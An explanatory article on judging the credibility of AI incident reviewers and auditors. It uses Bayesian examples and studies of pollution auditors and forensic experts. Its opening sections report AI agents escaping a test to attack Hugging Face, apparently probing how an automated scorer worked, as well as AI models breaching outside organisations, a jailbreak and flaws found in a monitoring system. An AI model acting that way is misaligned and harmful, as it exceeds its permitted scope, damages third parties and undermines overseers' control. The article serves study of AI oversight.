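# How to weigh conflicts of interest and credibility in AI incident reviews and audits

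## Who reviews AI incidents, and what can make their word doubtful

An incident review is an inquiry into what happened in an AI incident and why. The company that built the AI system usually holds nearly all the records needed for the review, so the public learns about an incident from the company, from outsiders to whom the company has given access, and from commentators who rely on what the others publish. Any of them may have a stake in how the incident is described.

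In July 2026, many AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR took no payment, but it can do this kind of work only if developers give it access. In a footnote to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators acknowledged that their report might make companies less willing to call in outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this possibility had affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They added that they stood by their substantive conclusions.

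A reader who discards the report loses the fullest outside account of what the agents did, written by people with access to the agents' transcripts. Ignoring the warning that the investigators included would make just as little sense.

### Who reports, and what they can see

A reviewer is anyone who carries out an incident review, an audit or a model evaluation (a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do). Developers also review themselves, and nobody can see more of the evidence than they can. OpenAI's 37-page report on the July attack on Hugging Face covered events from before the attack to the days after it. But developers also decide what to leave out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt its researchers gave the agents and contained no code, whereas Hugging Face's own post-mortem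 did include code. Developers also may not have read the records they hold. OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents were behind the attack.

A company can also invite outsiders to review some of the same material. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is based in Berkeley and funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. For the July incident, two of its staff worked with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises reviewing a period that OpenAI had defined. They could read the agents' written reasoning, but checking OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes was outside their scope. The company also benefits from inviting reviewers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external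 testing* (2025) lists building trust in the company's own evaluations and safeguards among its reasons for inviting outside experts.

An embedded evaluator is an invited outside reviewer who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Outside testers have mostly reached models through external interfaces shortly before release, but an embedded evaluator could also study internal systems and documents and talk to staff. Jacob Charnock and colleagues argue in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this access matters because many risks depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. Apollo Research, a small group that tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, is trying a limited version. It announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people would work within OpenAI for four months.

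An audit has the narrower job of checking a developer's safety claims or practices against a stated standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying every finding to a defined boundary, including the version tested and the uses covered, so that a pass for one version does not carry over to the next. The auditor sees the evidence relevant to the standard, and may correctly report a pass without examining a danger that the standard omits. METR did something close to this kind of audit when it checked one section of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, partly against a warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

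Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting round the model's safeguards, within six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Government evaluators also depend on what the developer gives them and when, even though they sell nothing to the developer.

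Critics publicly fault a developer or reviewer that nobody engaged them to examine. They mostly have only public information, but that can be enough. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), makes a comparison that any reader can repeat. It sets a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of employee-level access beside the terms the company announced two months later, which provided for short pilots without access to the company's Slack messages.

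### Kinds of conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is an interest that could sway a reviewer's judgment, whether or not it does. Pointing one out describes the reviewer's situation, and a reviewer with a conflict can still write an accurate report.

Payment is the most familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and funds the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Money a reviewer hopes to earn also counts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives the example of METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, during which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed the talks, but the conflict checklist it used asked only about simultaneous employment, so the recorded answer was "No".

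Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, the company it examines. The two have run a joint business group since December 2025, and according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Accenture helps promote the use of Anthropic's tools in other firms. A damning safety report would make those tools harder to sell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies.

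A reviewer can own part of an AI company, or the company can own part of the reviewer. Goodfire, a firm that builds tools for studying the inner workings of models, took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic still holds its stake or has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic does have influence, its rivalry with OpenAI would push Goodfire to judge OpenAI harshly, while Goodfire's working relationship with OpenAI pushes it towards leniency. Knowing that a conflict exists is therefore not enough to tell a reader which way to correct for it.

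Access dependence is a reviewer's reliance on the reviewed company for data, models, credits or future invitations. METR refuses payment from AI companies, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in the August investigation. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power. This kind of conflict is harder to remove than payment, because donors can replace a company's fees but only OpenAI can give a reviewer access to its logs.

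Personal ties are common across the field. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and it disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has also worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. That is surely true in a field of a few dozen organisations. Excluding everyone with a friend at a developer would rule out many of the people able to do the work.

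Ideology is a conflict of interest when one particular result would vindicate a reviewer's or critic's convictions. Someone who already expected AI to become dangerous, for example, might read ambiguous transcripts as signs of danger. One of the August investigators published a personal essay in the week of the report, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which describes the attack as a major warning shot and possibly the last. The essay isn't enough to show bias, because it came after the investigation and the investigator may have formed that view from the evidence. Only the investigator's earlier statements could show whether they already held it.

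Finally, a reviewer may have to judge its own work. Apollo Research had previously worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing aims its developers do not share. Its new task includes finding out whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control. The conflict looks mild, since the earlier work was itself a test of OpenAI's methods, but a bad result could still cast doubt on Apollo's earlier conclusions. In August, METR's investigators had far too many transcripts to read by hand, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, although other instances of that model had taken part in the attack. METR wrote that it had noticed no deliberately misleading analysis but could not rule it out.

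### Credibility and undisclosed failure

Conflicts of interest are only one reason to doubt a source. Credibility is how far a reader can rely on a source's word, given its competence, honesty and chance to observe. A conflict mostly threatens honesty, which here includes the small choices of emphasis people make without noticing. It doesn't affect competence or the chance to observe, and a reviewer without any conflict may lack both.

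What reviewers conclude often depends on which records they can see. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* drew on Hugging Face's forensic work, which had counted roughly 17,600 automated actions, and described the agents' goal as stealing the test's solutions. Investigators with access to the agents' written reasoning later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The two accounts could differ without anyone being dishonest or incompetent, because the later investigators had records that show intentions better than server logs do.

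A company can also limit what an honest and able reviewer tells the public. Editorial control is the company's power to change, delay or block what the reviewer publishes. METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about the evaluation.

An undisclosed failure is a reviewer's or critic's own relevant error, breach or misconduct that it should have made public but did not. METR told its readers that an analysis agent had missed a large amount of data while making an early draft of a figure, and that the investigators did not realise this for some time. Because METR disclosed the error, it is not an undisclosed failure, and readers can use it to judge the method. If METR had discovered the gap after publication and kept quiet, the same mistake would have raised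 doubts about its honesty as well as its competence.

### Trust in the source, strength of the evidence, truth of the claim

Whether a source is trustworthy, how strong its evidence is, and whether its claim is true are three different questions, though people who argue about reviewers tend to treat them as one. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows why they need separate answers.

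METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check. Even readers who think very highly of METR therefore have little evidence to examine. By contrast, readers can check thezvi's comparison of a promise and a set of terms without trusting the blogger at all, because both documents are public.

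The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a reviewer would have published the same reassuring sentence in either case, the ratio is one, and the sentence is not evidence for the claim.

An interested party's claim isn't false just because no one has verified it. After METR and Redwood tested its monitoring system, OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability they found that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying it fixed the problems, and the public evidence is thin, but the statement may well be correct.

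A report's content can sometimes help readers judge whether to trust it. A finding against interest is one that harms the interest readers suspect its source of serving. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If METR had wanted only to please Anthropic, it could have left out the second finding.

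### The events of 2026

- 8–21 July: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.
- 30 July to September: Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, and then a fourth hacking incident, which Reuters (September 2026) covered in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.
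- 26 August: METR and Redwood Research published their outside report on the Hugging Face attack on the same day as OpenAI published its own.
- 12 September: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.
- 29 September: Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.
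- October: OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, while two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).
- 22 October: METR and Redwood Research published a summary of the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system that they had carried out between 21 July and 11 August.
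- 5 November: METR published its assessment of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, together with its review of part of Anthropic's risk report.
- 16 November: In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the research nonprofit Transluce as its first embedded assessors.

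## Calculating how much a conflict should lower the weight of a finding

A conflict of interest makes a reviewer's report weaker evidence. How much weaker depends mostly on how likely the conflict is to have decided the verdict and on which verdict it favors. A short calculation can combine the two. The inputs are rough, but the result is good enough to rule out some common mistakes, such as ignoring everything a conflicted reviewer reports.

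### Bayes' rule for an auditor without a conflict

Suppose an auditor with no conflict of interest checks AI systems and calls each one "safe" or "unsafe". It says "safe" for 90% of the systems that are safe and for 10% of those that are not. The likelihood ratio of a "safe" verdict is therefore 90% divided by 10%, which is 9.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

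odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A reader who thinks the system is as likely to be safe as unsafe starts at odds of 1 to 1. After a "safe" verdict the odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A more sceptical reader who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, ends at 1 to 1, or 50%. The two readers still disagree about the system, but they gave the verdict the same weight, since each multiplied their starting odds by 9.

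### What a conflict does to each verdict

Now suppose the company pays the auditor, and the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the auditor would say "safe" whatever it found. If the system is safe, such a rubber-stamp auditor says "safe" every time and an honest auditor says it 90% of the time, which averages 95%. If the system is unsafe, the figures are 100% and 10%, which average 55%. The likelihood ratio of "safe" falls from 9 to 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. A reader who started at even odds ends up 63% confident that the system is safe, instead of 90%.

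Bias towards the company lowers the weight only of findings that favour the company, so an "unsafe" verdict keeps all its weight. An auditor that approves every system would never give that verdict, so one that gives it must have reported what it found. Unsafe systems get the verdict 45% of the time and safe systems 5% of the time, so the ratio is still 9.

For a hostile critic, the two ratios swap. If there is a 50% chance that the critic will say "unsafe" whatever the evidence, an "unsafe" finding has a ratio of about 1.7 and a "safe" finding has a ratio of 9. A "safe" finding from such a critic therefore deserves as much weight as one from an equally competent person with no stake.

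Extra skill adds little weight to a "safe" finding from an auditor under suspicion. Even if the honest auditor never made a mistake, a 50% chance of a rubber stamp would keep the ratio of "safe" at 2 and the reader's confidence at 67%. Reducing the suspicion helps far more, as these figures for the original auditor show. The ratio of "unsafe" is 9 in every row.

| Chance that the auditor is a rubber stamp | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Probability that the system is safe, starting from 50% |
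|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 90% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 25% | 2.8 | 74% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 56% |

A 10% suspicion removes almost half of the ratio. *A defense of Columbo (and of the use of Bayesian inference in forensics)* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, gives a similar example. A witness reports the colour of a ball from one of two boxes, but rolls a die first and gives the wrong colour on a six. The likelihood ratio drops from about 13 to about 4, and its logarithm, the weight of the evidence, drops from 1.1 to 0.58. Such doubt weakens one very strong piece of evidence much more than it weakens many weaker, independent ones. A report with ten modest findings may therefore lose less weight under suspicion than a report with one sweeping verdict, provided that a single conflict could not have shaped all ten.

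Bias also differs from incompetence. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) gives a probabilistic account of how to assess witnesses and instruments that cannot be fully trusted. Their earlier paper, *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), treats a source as either fully reliable or no better than a randomiser, which says "yes" with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. A rubber stamp is the extreme case where that probability is 100%. An incompetent auditor is closer to a coin-flipper. If the auditor in the example had a 50% chance of deciding by coin flip, the ratio would be about 2.3 for both "safe" and "unsafe", so both verdicts would lose weight.

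The coin-flip figures also apply when a reader knows that a conflict exists but not which way it biases the finding, as with Goodfire's assessment of OpenAI. If the reader puts the chance of bias in each direction at 25%, both praise and criticism from Goodfire have a ratio of about 2.3.

### When a second auditor agrees

A company can respond to doubts about one auditor by bringing in another. Suppose the second is as accurate as the first and just as likely to be a rubber stamp. If their biases are independent, the reader can multiply their likelihood ratios. Two "safe" verdicts then have a combined ratio of 1.73 × 1.73, or about 3.0, which raises the probability that the system is safe from 50% to 75%.

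Suppose instead that the two share one source of bias, such as fear of losing the same company's cooperation, so that either both are rubber stamps or neither is. If the system is safe, both always say "safe" if they are rubber stamps and do so 81% of the time if they are honest, which averages to 90.5%. If the system is unsafe, both say "safe" 50.5% of the time. The ratio is about 1.8, and the probability that the system is safe is 64%, compared with 63% after the first verdict alone.

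Adding auditors who share the same bias eventually weakens the evidence that a system is safe. Ten "safe" verdicts have a likelihood ratio of only 1.35. Ten honest auditors who each misjudge one safe system in ten would all call a safe system "safe" only 35% of the time, so unanimous agreement starts to suggest a cause other than the system's safety.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn and colleagues (2016) found the same effect in police identity parades, where witnesses try to pick the culprit out of a line of people. From earlier experiments, they estimated that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13%. They also assumed a 1% chance that the police had run the parade badly, for instance by choosing stand-ins who did not match the description, in which case each witness would pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally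 likely at the start, confidence in the suspect's guilt begins to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%, however many agree. They compare this with an ancient Jewish rule under which a court had to acquit a defendant whom every judge had condemned.

A dissenting auditor has the opposite effect. When one auditor says "safe" and the other says "unsafe", the result depends on whether they share a bias. If either both are biased or neither is, the dissent shows that neither would say "safe" regardless of the evidence. Both verdicts regain their full ratio of 9 and cancel out, which leaves the probability that the system is safe at 50%. If the biases are independent, the dissent shows only that the dissenter is not biased in this way. The "safe" verdict keeps its weak ratio of 1.7, and the probability falls to 16%.

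Agreement can also be worthless when nobody has a conflict. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, even if the guru is usually right. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert's agreement counts only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. An expert who agrees 80% of the time in both cases adds nothing. The two auditors with a shared bias barely pass this test. After the first says "safe", the second also says "safe" 95% of the time if the system is safe and 92% if it is not.

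Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add evidence. The second expert may reach the conclusion by a separate route, as two eyewitnesses or two experiments do. Or the expert may start from the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first expert missed, and agree only after answering them. The second way matters more for AI incidents, because often only the developer holds the records. A second reviewer who reads the same OpenAI logs can still test an explanation the first reviewer did not consider, but can't make up for logs that OpenAI never handed over.

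Counting names on reports is a poor way to measure support. The METR and Redwood investigators of the July attack worked together from the same records, so their agreement was closer to one verdict than to two. OpenAI's four embedded assessors all need its permission to do that work. Four favourable reports from them would be stronger evidence than one, since their funding and other ties differ, but weaker than four from organisations that did not all depend on OpenAI. Goldman adds that when experts split, the smaller group can deserve more weight if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other.

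Going back to the same auditor can help. Bovens and Hartmann compare two positive reports from one source with one report each from two independent sources. In one example, each source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source says "yes" only 20% of the time. Two reports from one source raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while reports from two sources raise it to 77%. The single source does better here because an unreliable source would rarely say "yes" twice, so the repetition is some evidence that it is reliable. This advantage disappears if an unreliable source would say "yes" at least half the time. If an auditor is suspected of approving everything, a second favourable report on the same point adds nothing.

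Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive report from the same source, on a different point, can lower the probability of the main claim. This happens when the reader has little trust in the source, an unreliable source would probably say "yes" anyway, and each point is weak evidence for the main claim. A review that clears a company on a long list of minor points could make a wary reader more doubtful.

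### Findings against interest

American courts apply similar reasoning in one exception to their rule against hearsay. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, and courts usually exclude it, partly because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) allows statements against the speaker's own interest. *Facially Exculpatory Yet Inherently Incriminating* (2019) explains that this exception applies only if the speaker is unavailable, so it is a fallback for when questioning is impossible. AI reviewers are usually available, and readers can ask them to defend both adverse and favourable findings.

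The limits of the exception are also useful. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a U.S. Supreme Court case, police had stopped Reginald Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine in his car. Harris admitted transporting it and said it belonged to Williamson. He later refused to testify, and the trial judge let a federal agent repeat his whole account to the jury. The Court accepted that even people who are not especially honest tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. But it held that this gives no support to the other things they say at the same time. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," the majority wrote. Naming Williamson did Harris little harm and might have earned him a shorter sentence.

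Justice Kennedy and two colleagues would have let a jury hear neutral statements that came with a genuine confession. Justice Ginsburg and three others would have excluded everything Harris said. She reasoned that he lost little by confessing, because the police had caught him with the drugs and a denial was unlikely to work. By the same reasoning, a company's admission is strong evidence only if the company could plausibly have avoided making it.

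OpenAI's statement that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face was plainly against its interest, so readers had good reason to believe it. That admission gives very little support to OpenAI's later statement that it had patched the vulnerabilities METR and Redwood found in its monitoring system. The later statement favours the company, so readers should judge it separately.

In the rubber-stamp example, an adverse finding adds more credibility to the rest of the report than the U.S. Supreme Court would allow. If a rubber stamp never reports anything adverse, one adverse finding proves that the auditor is honest and restores the full ratio of 9 to every favourable finding in the same report. An auditor could exploit readers who reason this way by admitting a small fault to make them trust a large claim.

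Now suppose that biased auditors admit minor faults a third as often as honest ones do, and that minor faults are equally common in safe and unsafe systems. If an auditor admits a minor fault and then calls the system safe, the ratio is about 2.8, which is better than 1.7 but far below 9. If biased auditors admit minor faults as often as honest ones, the admission makes no difference. Readers should therefore ask how much a concession hurt the company. METR's finding about Anthropic's early-warning threshold was more damaging than a complaint about unclear documentation would have been. It is some reason to put more trust in METR's accompanying judgment that the risk was low, but not to treat that judgment as if METR were independent of Anthropic.

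### Limits of the model

The chance of bias is a guess, and the reports alone cannot settle it. An honest auditor of safe systems and an auditor who approves everything would both produce a long run of "safe" verdicts. Outside data can help a little. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. If bias explained the whole gap, about 87% of the company-sponsored studies would have reached favourable conclusions whatever the evidence. But companies may also have sponsored studies of drugs that already looked promising, which would produce a gap without any bias.

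Guessing also lets in readers' own biases, since someone who dislikes a verdict can decide afterwards that the auditor was probably a rubber stamp. Readers do better to choose a low and a high figure for the chance of bias before reading the verdict, and then check whether the difference changes their conclusion. A reader who starts at even odds and needs to be 95% sure that a system is safe should not rely on the example auditor's "safe" alone, whether the chance of bias is 10% or 50%. The figures may need revising later, for example if the auditor turns out to have hidden an earlier mistake.

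Bias is usually partial. An auditor with a friend at the company might report clear dangers honestly but give the company the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. Suppose this auditor calls 98% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones "safe". A "safe" finding is then about 3.3 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. An "unsafe" finding is 35 times as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one (70% against 2%). This auditor's criticism therefore deserves more weight than the unbiased auditor's, because this auditor so rarely criticises a safe system.

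Bias can also change a report's wording without changing its verdict. In August, METR admitted that it could not rule out deliberately misleading work by its AI analysis agents. An investigator who wanted to please OpenAI could have cut that caveat and reported only that METR had noticed no such work. The remaining statements would have been true, but many readers would have taken them as stronger assurance than the evidence supported. METR's footnote about its judgment calls concerned this kind of influence.

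The choice of what to examine can matter as much as bias in the verdict. The auditor with no conflict in the earlier example might work under a scope, set by the company, that excludes all the dangers in half of unsafe systems. The auditor will call those systems "safe" 90% of the time, the same rate as for safe systems. Overall it says "safe" for 90% of safe systems and 50% of unsafe ones, a ratio of 1.8. Its "safe" finding then gives the reader about as much evidence as one from an auditor with a 50% chance of being a rubber stamp. If the report states its scope, readers can at least check for this problem, whereas they can rarely check an auditor's motives.

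## What experiments show about paid and chosen reviewers

Readers can rarely check a reviewer's motives, but researchers can test whether changing a reviewer's incentives changes the findings. In experiments with pollution auditors in India and forensic psychologists in the United States, findings shifted in favour of whoever the reviewer was working for. Most studies of drug trials and financial markets find a similar pattern, but they are weaker evidence and some disagree.

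### How an interest reaches a finding

American law requires companies listed on the stock market to hire outside auditors at their own expense. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes several ways this can weaken an audit. A company picks its auditor and can replace it, and is more likely to do so after a critical report. Auditors often go on to work for the companies they audit. Accounting firms also sell those companies other services, and by 1999 non-audit services brought in 66% of the largest firms' revenues. A big accounting firm can survive losing one client, but the career of the partner in charge of that client's audit may depend on keeping the client.

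Reviewers can be biased without lying. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it and to examine unwelcome evidence more harshly, usually without noticing. Professional auditors do this too. Moore and colleagues offer a hypothesis about how this bias might build up over several years in cases like Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its misleading accounts. In their account, an auditor first accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. A year later the client goes slightly further, and the auditor accepts that as well, because objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. By the fourth year, auditor and client are covering up their past practices together.

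Moore and colleagues also cite experiments in which people were more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Financial auditors are in this position because they judge accounts drawn up by the client. METR was too when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, because it had to say whether it agreed with a risk judgment Anthropic had written.

Biased reviewers may sincerely believe they are being objective. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared people's public statements with their private judgments. Ties to an interested party swayed both, even when people had clear incentives to be objective, which suggests that they believed their own biased assessments. A reviewer's denial of bias is therefore almost no evidence of objectivity. In 2000 an accounting representative told American regulators,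 "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being," and he may have believed it even if it was false.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that they had only indirect evidence on whether a client's power to hire and fire auditors makes real audits worse. An experiment in India later tested this much more directly.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

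Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules already required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

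The system still worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For two years, the other had a new system with four changes:

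- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid according to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

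Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust that boilers give off. They reported 73% in a narrow band just below the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

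The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with the 14% that the colleges found.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio of a "compliant" reading.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Auditor assigned, centrally paid and checked |
|---|---|---|
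| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a "compliant" reading | 1.5 | 7 |

The ratios are approximate, because the last two rows assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, and because pollution varies from day to day. The difference between them is still large. A "compliant" reading from an auditor the plant had hired was slightly weaker evidence than a "safe" verdict from the earlier example auditor with a 50% chance of being a rubber stamp. Under the new system, a "compliant" reading was almost as strong as a "safe" verdict from the example auditor with no conflict.

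In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that readings under the new one were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The same firm deserved more trust in one job than in another, so the new system did not get its results by finding more honest auditors. Asking whether METR or Accenture is trustworthy in general can therefore overlook the important matter of the terms on which it carried out a particular review.

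About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at plants under the new system than at the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports gave plants a reason to clean up only when they expected the regulator to act.

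The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. The researchers had too few plants to test them separately. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, since reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the bonus started at the same time for everyone in the new system, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditors at plants under the old system also seemed to report more accurately if they had recently had a surprise check, though this evidence is more tentative.

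There are no separate estimates of the effects of random assignment and central payment, the two changes people usually have in mind when they call for independent reviewers. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can look for a lenient one. If auditors are randomly assigned but paid too little, they have little reason to do the measurements. If pay rises without checks, auditors might keep the extra money without doing better work, or return it to the plant as a kickback.

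The researchers also warn that the benefits might shrink over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. Other industries might respond differently. Still, this is the best evidence available that an auditor's terms of work can change its findings, because plants received those terms at random and someone other than the auditor measured the true values.

### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

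Pollution auditors can invent a number, but bias can also affect experts who read a file carefully and give an honest opinion. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the risk posed by offenders. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

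The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes a realistic experiment. Researchers offered experienced experts a two-day workshop on tests used to assess sexually violent offenders. In return, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. Weeks later, they met a real attorney and scored four case files, not knowing that every expert had the same four.

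Experts who believed they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they worked for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

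One of the tests was the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), which has a maximum score of 40. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, prosecution experts scored offenders about three points higher on average than defence experts in the three main cases. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs. Some experts showed no bias, so the average gap doesn't show which individuals were swayed.

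In real trials, lawyers can choose experts who already tend to give high or low scores. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* notes that this could not explain the gap in the experiment, because the researchers decided which side each expert would believe they were on. The gap may therefore be larger in real cases, where lawyers can select sympathetic experts who then lean further towards their side. A company that picks its own reviewer could benefit from both effects.

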